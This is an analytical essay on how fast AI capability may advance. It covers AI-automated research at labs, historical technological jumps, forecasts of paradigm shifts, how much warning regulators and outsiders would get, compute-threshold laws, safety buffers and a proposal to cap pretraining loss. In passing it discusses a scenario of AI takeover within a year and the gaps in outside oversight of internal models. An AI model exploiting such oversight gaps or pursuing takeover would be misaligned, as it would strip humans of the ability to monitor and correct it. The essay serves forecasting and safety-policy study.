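Agents also change the expected length of a head start. The table uses the earlier example of five groups that each succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year.

| Who has agents that search ten times as fast | Average wait for the first discovery | Average head start |
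|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 months | 6 months |
| All five groups | 15 days | 18 days |
| One group | 7 weeks | 6 months if that group is first, which happens 71% of the time |

The calculation treats every attempt as independent. Agents that run on the same model may try the same ideas in the same order, so 10,000 of them probably explore less than 10,000 people would. If rival groups also use that model, they are more likely to duplicate each other's discoveries and to miss the same ones.

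### Where discovery has sped up

Single successes cannot show whether the overall rate of discovery has risen. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR looked for changes in slope in public records of software flaws, mathematics and algorithms. The sharpest change was in security vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. The last column of the table converts the 2026 counts to a full year.

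| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

The reports credit AI with a little under half of the 2026 discoveries in OpenSSL and cURL but only 1% of Microsoft's, so AI's share of the larger increases is uncertain. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose much less.

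METR found some acceleration in mathematics. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January, and AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The count of three predates the Navier–Stokes proof, so it understates what AI had done by the end of the year.

The seven records of algorithmic progress showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has kept gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware. AI agents have contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun, but they account for only a small share of its overall progress. METR finds this puzzling because a January 2026 paper reported advances on all five optimization problems its authors tried, at trivial cost.

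The contrast may arise partly because the records measure different things. Ten times as much searching can find about ten times as many vulnerabilities, as long as plenty remain. A speed record improves only when someone finds a method faster than the best so far. In Jones's model with an exponential tail, ten times as many attempts raise the expected best by ln 10, or about 2.3 units, however good the record already is. AI training is between these two cases, because a new method has to improve on the existing system, but many improvements can accumulate.

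Secrecy is another possible reason, because AI companies have little incentive to publish methods that make training cheaper. The examples they do announce are modest. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This shortened the whole training run by 1%.

### How much AI research AI already does

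In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. But the data cover only six months and rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure its share of progress, since companies can hand over the easiest work first.

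Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a more direct measure of progress, METR's assessment of Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On these figures, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's progress to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times its rate before October 2025.

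Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also get 1.7, which is more than they had expected by now. All of them now think AI systems will probably become such good researchers in 2027 that a company would choose them over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Other evidence suggests that agents are much better at some parts of research than others. METR published a further update on AI capabilities in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so,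 the best models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task within a year.

Models also perform worse on companies' own work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times those Google measured on its own.

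Judging which distant ideas to combine is still difficult for models, so for now agents probably help most with testing and refining combinations that people already consider promising.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Faster research produces better models, which can speed up research again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages:

1. Better models do more research work.
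2. More research work increases the total research effort, which also depends on computation for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better models.

Whether progress levels off or accelerates depends on how large the gain from each trip around the loop is compared with the previous gain. Suppose a new method adds 10 points to a model's capability, and each trip produces a gain 70% as large as the last. The gains are 10, 7, 4.9 and so on, and they add up to about 33 points. If each gain is 120% as large as the last, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and progress accelerates until something else limits it.

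Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second. If computation for experiments stays fixed, the benefit of extra labour depends on how well labour can replace computation:

| Increase in research labour | Effort if labour replaces computation fairly well | Effort if it replaces it poorly | Effort if it cannot replace it |
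|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | no change |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times | no change |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.0 times | no change |

The second column is the square root of *L*, the increase in labour. Cotra's estimate that doubling Anthropic's overall progress took about ten times as much labour rests on the same assumption. The third column is 2/(1/*L* + 1), so effort can never more than double.

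If AI has already nearly doubled progress, the last column is wrong and the third is hard to defend. Davidson makes a similar argument against economists who expect a severe bottleneck. But today's figures come from the first tenfold increase in labour, so they can't show what happens after the next hundredfold increase. They would fit a limit at five times the original effort just as well, and that limit would still stop the acceleration later.

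The loop would also weaken if many improvements appear only at larger scale. An agent can run thousands of small experiments and never see how much a method like the transformer helps at full scale. Davidson counts METR's statement that it foresees no bottlenecks as evidence against this worry. Outsiders can't check that statement because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Agents could partly solve the scale problem by testing each method at several model sizes and extrapolating, but the largest training runs would still take months.

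On the third stage, some recent progress came more easily than expected, especially from reinforcement learning. Davidson takes this as slight evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had assumed. He concludes that the whole loop could either keep going or fade. Even if it fades, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, which is already faster than he thinks society can handle.

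### A steeper slope, and jumps where a backlog exists

So far, automated search seems mainly to raise the steady rate of AI progress rather than cause sudden jumps. METR estimates that the rate is 1.9 times what it was, but the public records of better algorithms do not show an increase. A faster steady rate can still undermine safety work. At 1.9 times the old rate, AI would advance as much in the 18 months it takes to build a safety test as it used to in almost three years.

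Jumps are more likely where searchers face a large backlog and can check each result cheaply. For example, searchers found 39 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL in seven months. At the 2025 rate of six a year, that would have taken 6.5 years, so it was a jump of almost six years by the AI Impacts formula, although six discoveries in one year are weak evidence of a trend. AI training also has a backlog of published techniques that nobody has tried together. Each serious test of a combination costs far more than checking a piece of code, so agents would probably work through this backlog gradually. But if a company saved up its agents' discoveries and used them all in one large training run, outsiders would see a single jump.

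A feedback loop that returned more than 100% would be more serious than either, because the rate of progress would keep rising. This might be hard to see in advance from the capability curve, but the stages of the loop are measurable, and companies already track some of them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's report as implying that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. That judgement became public on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date.

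## Whether a new paradigm would arrive with warning

The transformer and reasoning models both combined parts that already worked, so outsiders could have read about the parts beforehand. An advance that depends on a part that has no earlier working version might come with less warning. Recent AI has no clear example of such an advance, so people who disagree about how much warning it would give argue from older technologies and the human brain.

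### Large jumps in older technologies

The main historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The researchers gathered suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly and found data for 38 measures in about 21 areas. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

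Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve had a robust jump of more than a century, and ten events caused all of these. These figures overstate how common jumps are because the researchers looked for technologies likely to have them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. One commenter finds that estimate reasonable but thinks it may be too high.

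Some of the ten events relied on known technology and others on a new principle:

| Event | Basis | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First non-stop flight across the Atlantic, 1919 | A modified bomber | 351 years in the speed of carrying weapons across |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | A more powerful rocket | About 500 years on the same measure |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | A chain reaction of splitting atoms | About 7,000 years in energy per weight |
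| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | A new family of ceramic materials | 140 years in working temperature |

The first two were easier to foresee. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could already fly about as fast as the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. Planes got faster for the next 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because they could not fly far enough. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record jumped to reflect all that progress at once. Similarly, Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a missile that coasts most of the way to another continent has to travel extremely fast. Someone who followed rocket speeds could therefore have predicted the jump.

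The new principles came with less useful warning. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had known about fission since early 1939, so outsiders could have learned of the principle six years ahead, but the United States built the bomb in secret. A weaker version did come first with superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the limit that theory seemed to allow. The next year, they found that YBCO, a related ceramic, did so at over 90 degrees above absolute zero.

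Only these two of the ten events clearly depended on newly discovered physics, so a large jump does not need a new principle. Most new principles also don't usually lead to large jumps. From a quick look, Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 comparable discoveries in basic science.

The survey covered two measures of AI, image recognition and chess, and found no jump equal to ten years of progress in either. AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend, and the best chess program of 2008 was about four years ahead of a much longer one. The survey did not count jumps of that size, but they are big enough to overtake a safety test that takes 18 months to build.

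### A learning method like the brain's

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case for expecting little warning in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He does not think large language models will ever become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found a company and build it into a large business without human help. He expects AGI to come from a different learning method, closer to the brain's, probably in 5 to 25 years.

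Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units that start out untrained, and it learns language, engineering and science. The instructions for building a brain must also fit into the human genome, which is quite small. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists and that nobody has found it yet.

He makes three unusual estimates about what happens once someone does:

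- Training a system to human level would need about one gaming graphics card, and less than a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022.
- Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions.
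- The same step would take between zero and two years on the calendar. At the low end, a single training run would cover all of it.

These estimates follow from how the two kinds of system learn. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early. A brain-like system would have to work out almost everything for itself, so for a long time it would look unimpressive next to them. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human takes most of the work, and going far beyond it takes little more. By the time such a system could do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have little work left.

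Byrnes also challenges people who expect gradual progress to name what would slow it down. The obstacle would have to allow the method to produce impressive results, but then keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Developers could easily add chips, increase speed and run more copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

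The brain is good evidence that a more efficient learning method is possible, but weaker evidence that people would get most of the benefit in one step. Some replies to *Foom & Doom 1* question whether any method is missing. One commenter notes that several network designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the shared limit could belong to the whole approach, as Byrnes would expect. The first commenter also quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets.

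Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. Evidence since then counts against this forecast, as Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example of something that large rewards had failed to solve, but a proof made with AI arrived in November 2026.

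This could make his scenario faster. Thirty person-years is about 60,000 hours of work, which the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem would finish in six hours. Agents may not be able to do this kind of research, and experiments take time however many agents there are. But if agents can do much of the research, the upper end of his range is too long.

### Advances from unpopular research

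In a 2025 online discussion, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, argued that major inventions come from combining ideas from outside the mainstream, and rarely from improving the best existing technology. Nobody invented the airplane by adjusting carriages, or the nuclear bomb by improving TNT. Ruthenis expects AGI to come the same way, from research that is currently out of favour, and to look like a natural development only in retrospect.

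Ruthenis argued about where the early signs would be, but declined to argue about whether capability would then jump. If Ruthenis is right about the signs, someone who tracks only the best language models could miss them. But unpopular research includes many ideas that will never work, so knowing where to look helps only a little.

### When only one part is missing

A system that lacks a single part could also improve suddenly when that part is added. The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes this possibility from the idea that AGI needs a great conceptual breakthrough. The last part could be small and still make a large difference, like a missing gear in a machine.

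Suppose a research task needs ten abilities, and a system succeeds only if all ten work. Nine of them work 95% of the time and the tenth works 1% of the time. If failures are independent, the system completes 0.6% of its tasks. Raising the tenth to 95% increases that to 60%, about a hundredfold improvement. Today's models already know far more than any person and work much faster, so a model that gained the one ability it lacked might be better than people at research almost immediately.

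Human differences offer some support for the idea of sudden jumps. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more able than an ordinary professor, though their brains must have been built much alike, and the wiki page cites a suggestion that a few small changes in design can have large effects. People also do far better science than chimpanzees, although the two species separated fairly recently. AI Impacts replies in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science. AI developers select for useful abilities all the time, so they would probably build something like a slightly worse human first.

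The arithmetic also assumes that the tenth ability goes from 1% to 95% in one step. If its first version works 10% of the time, the system completes 6% of its tasks, and developers can see the effect long before the rest of the gain arrives. In AI research, the missing ability may be judgement about which experiments are worth doing. On a related task, designing new tests of AI systems, the best models improved quickly but not in a single step, taking about a year to go from inadequate to borderline.

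People can also fill in for a part that an AI system lacks. AI Impacts gives the example of drivers, who have used computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. But people are too slow to fill in well for some abilities. A person who steers for a computer cannot react at its speed, and a person who checks an AI system's research plans slows the whole process to human speed. Removing that person could make research much faster, even if the AI's judgement had only just become good enough.

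### The case for a weaker version first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the best-known argument that a new paradigm would arrive with warning. He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would itself transform the economy and military power, so people would see large effects before the most dangerous systems existed.

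*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. But Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. The prediction also concerns the whole economy, where slow industries can hide a jump in one technology, so a dangerous ability could arrive before the growth figures changed.

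AI Impacts adds a reason to expect smooth progress in whatever people value most. If a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second were a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under, manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. The speed of guns might then jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since their energy per weight jumped but they were not clearly cheaper for the same effect. The argument works only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance, as *Missing gear for intelligence* hints. AI developers won't spend heavily to supply a missing part if they don't know which part their system lacks.

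Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gave Ruthenis a similar answer with historical examples. The switch from horses to cars was a break in design but brought hardly any jump in performance. Refrigerators were another example. Before them, people shipped natural ice from Maine, and early refrigerators leaked ammonia into the ice. Kwa accepts that rockets were a real break. He estimates that the switch from LSTMs to transformers less than doubled the rate at which loss fell.

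Kwa discusses a scenario in which one new idea in the 2030s leads to an AI takeover within a year. Progress would have to speed up about eightfold, to match the previous eight years in that one year. Kwa thinks it more likely that a new design would take about two years to overtake transformers, and that progress would then be 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

Eightfold changes have happened elsewhere, though. AI Impacts recorded these:

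| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years | 2.4 times |
| Aircraft speed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year | 14 times |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |

AI Impacts chose these trends because they looked abrupt, and most of them measure one narrow feature. Measures of a single product feature, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other measures. Similarly, OpenAI's 2026 results show a sharp break in pretraining loss but a steady rise in broad capability indexes. Kwa's twofold limit is therefore more believable for general ability than for a particular skill. This is only partly reassuring for safety staff, because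 a single skill, such as breaking into computers, can be dangerous by itself.

A forecast from 2021 also counts slightly against the gradual view. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, each estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said under 4% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so this narrow skill improved faster than a careful gradualist expected. One forecast is little evidence, though, and Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before large economic effects.

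### How soon another advance like the transformer might come

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects nine more years before an equally large advance and gives a 25% chance that it comes within three.

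The formula behind these numbers is

chance of a new paradigm within *t* years = *t* / (*t* + *a*)

where *a* is the current paradigm's age. It follows from assuming that we are equally likely to be at any point between the last paradigm and the next. Let *T* be the remaining wait, so that the share of the interval already over is *a*/(*a* + *T*). The wait is shorter than *t* if this share is greater than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Because every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*), which equals *t*/(*t* + *a*). With *a* = 9 and *t* = 3, it gives 3/12, or 25%.

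The result depends heavily on which earlier advances count as comparable. Alexander works out the middle two rows of this table, apart from the last column, and the same formula gives the rest:

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
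| Deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The shape of the formula matters less for the early years. If such advances arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance would reach 25% after 2.6 years instead of three. But the nine-year average comes from a single unfinished interval. Alexander's list has two advances of this size since 1967, deep learning and the transformer. At that rate, about one every 30 years, the chance would take about 8.5 years to reach 25%.

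Alexander replies that the field now has many more researchers than it did for most of that period. He thinks this growth roughly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and that AIs that do research will speed up progress further. But he also writes that leading companies will not risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If so, most of the extra researchers are working on something else, and their number is weak evidence of how soon a new paradigm will appear.

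The calculation differs from a forecast of AGI in two further ways. The next advance as large as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs. If only half of such advances would be enough, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and is sufficient falls to 12.5%. The estimate also covers both large recombinations, such as the transformer, and large advances that include an unprecedented part, so it does not show how often such parts appear.

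The calculation is a good reply to the people Alexander is answering, because needing a new paradigm is a poor reason to be confident that AGI is decades away. But the formula gives only a base rate, so its result would be the same whether or not somebody had a working prototype.

### From invention to full use

It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly provide enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

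The computation itself would be quick. Suppose a company tests a new method in a series of runs, each ten times as large as the last, and has enough chips to finish the largest in 100 days. The run before that takes ten days, the one before that one day, and the whole series about 111 days.

Other delays would remain. Reasoning models are the best recent example. OpenAI already had large data centers and strong base models but still needed at least 17 months to get from its prototype to o3. A less familiar method could take longer. Developers might have to write new software for their chips, and a method that works one step at a time, as the LSTM does, would leave much of the chips' computing power unused. Developers also need the chips to serve customers and train other models. A delay of one to two years therefore seems more realistic than five years or a few weeks, though this estimate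 rests mainly on one case.

Alexander also predicts that a new paradigm would take over where language models stopped and continue at about the same rate. Such smooth progress is more likely when scaling is slow, so this prediction fits poorly with his point about chips. If a company can go from small trials to a full-size run in a few months, a method whose advantage grows with scale could be far ahead of language models by the time anyone outside the company sees a result.

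### The first working version and who has it

Byrnes and Christiano disagree most about how good the first useful version of a new paradigm would be. In the well-documented AI cases, the first version was weak. Attention began as an addition to recurrent translation systems, and OpenAI's reasoning prototype could do only school-level mathematics. But these were all improvements to systems that learned by imitating people. Byrnes argues that a system that learns without imitation would behave differently, and past language models can't show whether he is right. AlphaZero is some evidence for his view, but board games have fixed rules and perfect feedback, which make learning from scratch much easier than it would be in science or business.

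The number of groups that could use the method depends on its cost. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people or groups could eventually train a superintelligence from scratch, so monitoring large data centers would not reveal who was doing it. With so many groups able to try, the first group's lead would be short unless it kept the method secret. Byrnes thinks a group with a large lead could use it for careful testing, but that this would gain months at best.

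These assumptions lead to very different amounts of warning:

| First useful version | Who could use it | Computation | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Many groups | Needs larger data centers than anyone has | Several years, mostly in public |
| Weak | One or a few companies | Fits in existing data centers | One to two years, much of it inside the company |
| Nearly complete | Many groups | A few chips | Two years at most, and possibly none |

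The scenario in the middle row seems the most likely for the next few years. Developers have usually built weak versions first, and the companies that would scale up a promising method already own the chips. The scenario in the last row requires several of Byrnes's assumptions to be right together, and there is little evidence for each. But it would be by far the hardest to prepare for, so even a fairly small chance of it matters.

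Even in Byrnes's scenario, there might be some warning, because he thinks the most important work happens in small experiments by researchers who publish their papers and code. But it would be hard to tell a promising experiment from the many that lead nowhere. A useful sign would be a small model that learns a task from far less data than a transformer of the same size, with an advantage that grows as both models get larger.

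## How much time safety work needs, and ways to secure it

Several signs of an advance in AI can appear before it comes into use, but until its release, the signs that best indicate its size are visible to the fewest people.

| Sign | Who can see it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published ingredients | Anyone who reads the research | Muon, public nine months before large Chinese models used it |
| A promising small experiment | The researchers, and others only if they publish | DeepSeekMath, seven months before o1-preview |
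| An internal prototype | Staff, and outside evaluators if the company admits them | OpenAI's reasoning prototype, about ten months before o1-preview |
| A large training run | The company, its suppliers and sometimes a regulator | Any run above 10²⁵ FLOP for a model sold in the European Union |
| A release | Everyone | o1-preview, seven months before o3 |

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, which can be well before training ends. The Commission then knows the size of the run but still has to guess what the model will be able to do.

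Outsiders have much less information about internal models. Kaplan's December 2026 article revealed three that Anthropic had not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the September model scored 181.8 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4. Outsiders learned this two to three months later. The November model scored 186.3, and Anthropic was already using it internally, so the public had no warning before that use began.

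Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could narrow this gap. Anthropic has begun working with some, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But these evaluators may be unable to show outsiders the evidence behind a warning. METR, for example, could disclose whether its conclusions about Anthropic depended on redacted evidence, but not the evidence itself.

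### How long safety work takes

| Work | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of o3 before release | March 2025 | April 2025 | 3 weeks |
| A laboratory trial of whether chatbots help novices with biology | June 2025 | Results in February 2026 | 8 months |
| OpenAI's safeguards for models with high biological capability | First framework, December 2023 | First use, July 2025 | 19 months |
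| Anthropic's safeguards against help with weapons and theft of models | First policy, September 2023 | First use, May 2025 | 20 months |
| California's safety law for frontier AI | First bill, February 2024 | In force, January 2026 | 23 months |
| The EU's rules for general-purpose models | First draft of the AI Act, April 2021 | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

METR ran its tests in three weeks, but most of them already existed. The biology trial, by the research group Active Site, took longer because it gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work. Developers had replaced the chatbots used in the trial by the time the results came out. The two rows on safeguards overstate how much time the work needed, since neither company needed the protections when it promised them.

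The EU's first draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on those rules, including the computation threshold, in December 2023, so even these later rules took 32 months to become enforceable. OpenAI released o1-preview six weeks after the Act entered into force.

Models also change while people are building the tests. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks agents can do, now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). At that rate it doubles five times in 18 months, so a team that starts an 18-month project today should design for tasks about 32 times as long as the ones agents can do now. METR found that Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports.

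Some protective work depends on people outside the AI companies. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its program for securing important systems. The bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Early access to a model helps defenders only if they have enough staff to act on what it finds.

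### Rules based on training computation

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation to define a frontier model. This threshold is easy to check in advance because developers have to plan the chips for a training run, but it is a useful guide to danger only if capability rises roughly in step with computation.

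Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on the day Kaplan's article came out that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. Some may have used more, and a single model above that threshold can bring its developer under the law. But duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover the models below the threshold, even those that set records. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

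Better methods are one reason for the mismatch. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after three years a model could match the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. At half that rate of improvement, it would need 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, although it would still need enormous computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

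Training after pretraining creates another gap. SB 53 counts the computation it uses, but that computation can be small compared with the gain in capability. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and a tenth as much for reinforcement learning. The total is 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still well under SB 53's threshold. Yet reasoning training of some kind took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o1. The EU's guidelines also count later training by the original developer, but another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation.

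Longer reasoning does not add to a model's total training compute. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10¹⁶. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, but the model's legal status is the same in both cases.

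Computation is still a reasonable way to decide which developers to examine more closely. The AI Act partly takes this approach, since the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, though it has to notice the model first.

### Safety buffers

A developer can allow for later improvements by stopping short of a dangerous level of capability. This gap, called the safety buffer, must be at least as large as the gain in capability that cheap improvements could bring after the developer has tested the model.

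In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and two co-authors estimated how much published techniques improve a model's performance. The techniques included better prompts, access to tools, programs that let a model work in several steps, and ways of choosing the best of many answers. Most improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a 20-fold increase would. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of what the original training run cost.

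Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP of effective computation, and the developer tests its models after every fourfold increase. A model could then be almost four times past its last test when somebody improves it. The warning level therefore has to be four times lower than the buffer alone would require:

| Expected later gain | Highest safe stopping point | Warning level with tests every fourfold increase |
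|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| Two independent fivefold gains | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Recombination matters in the last row. Someone who measured each technique separately and used the larger gain as the buffer would allow for a factor of five, but the two together give a factor of 25.

Reasoning models provide a rough check on the 2023 figures. GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch index. If it used ten times as much pretraining computation, which is only an outsider's guess, then o1's lead of 13.9 points over GPT-4o equals a 38-fold increase in computation, and o3's lead of 18.3 points equals a 120-fold increase. A developer who had set a 20-fold buffer in 2023 would have exceeded it with o1. This conversion comes from a single pair of models, and o3's training was probably not cheap, so these figures mainly suggest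 that past gains are a poor upper limit for future ones.

The leading AI companies once set fixed intervals for testing their models. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's framework that year required them after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, with warning tests that left a margin of safety.

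Later versions leave more to judgement. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tries to measure the full ability that a determined attacker could draw out of a model. Google DeepMind kept its warning tests but dropped the fixed schedule, and Anthropic moved in February 2026 to risk reports every three to six months. Companies that rely on judgement can allow for a new technique that a fixed multiple wouldn't account for. But outsiders then find it harder to tell whether a company has left a large enough safety margin, and three to six months is a long interval when capability is rising at twice its former rate.

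### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a series of shared stopping points. Developers would not go below an agreed pretraining loss until they had met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The next limit would then apply. According to KIberblick, one example of a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their chains of thought.

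Pachocki argues for using loss on the grounds that benchmarks quickly become too easy, while loss has remained the same yardstick for years and has tended to fall before new abilities appeared. Loss can also give warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when it can still decide not to continue.

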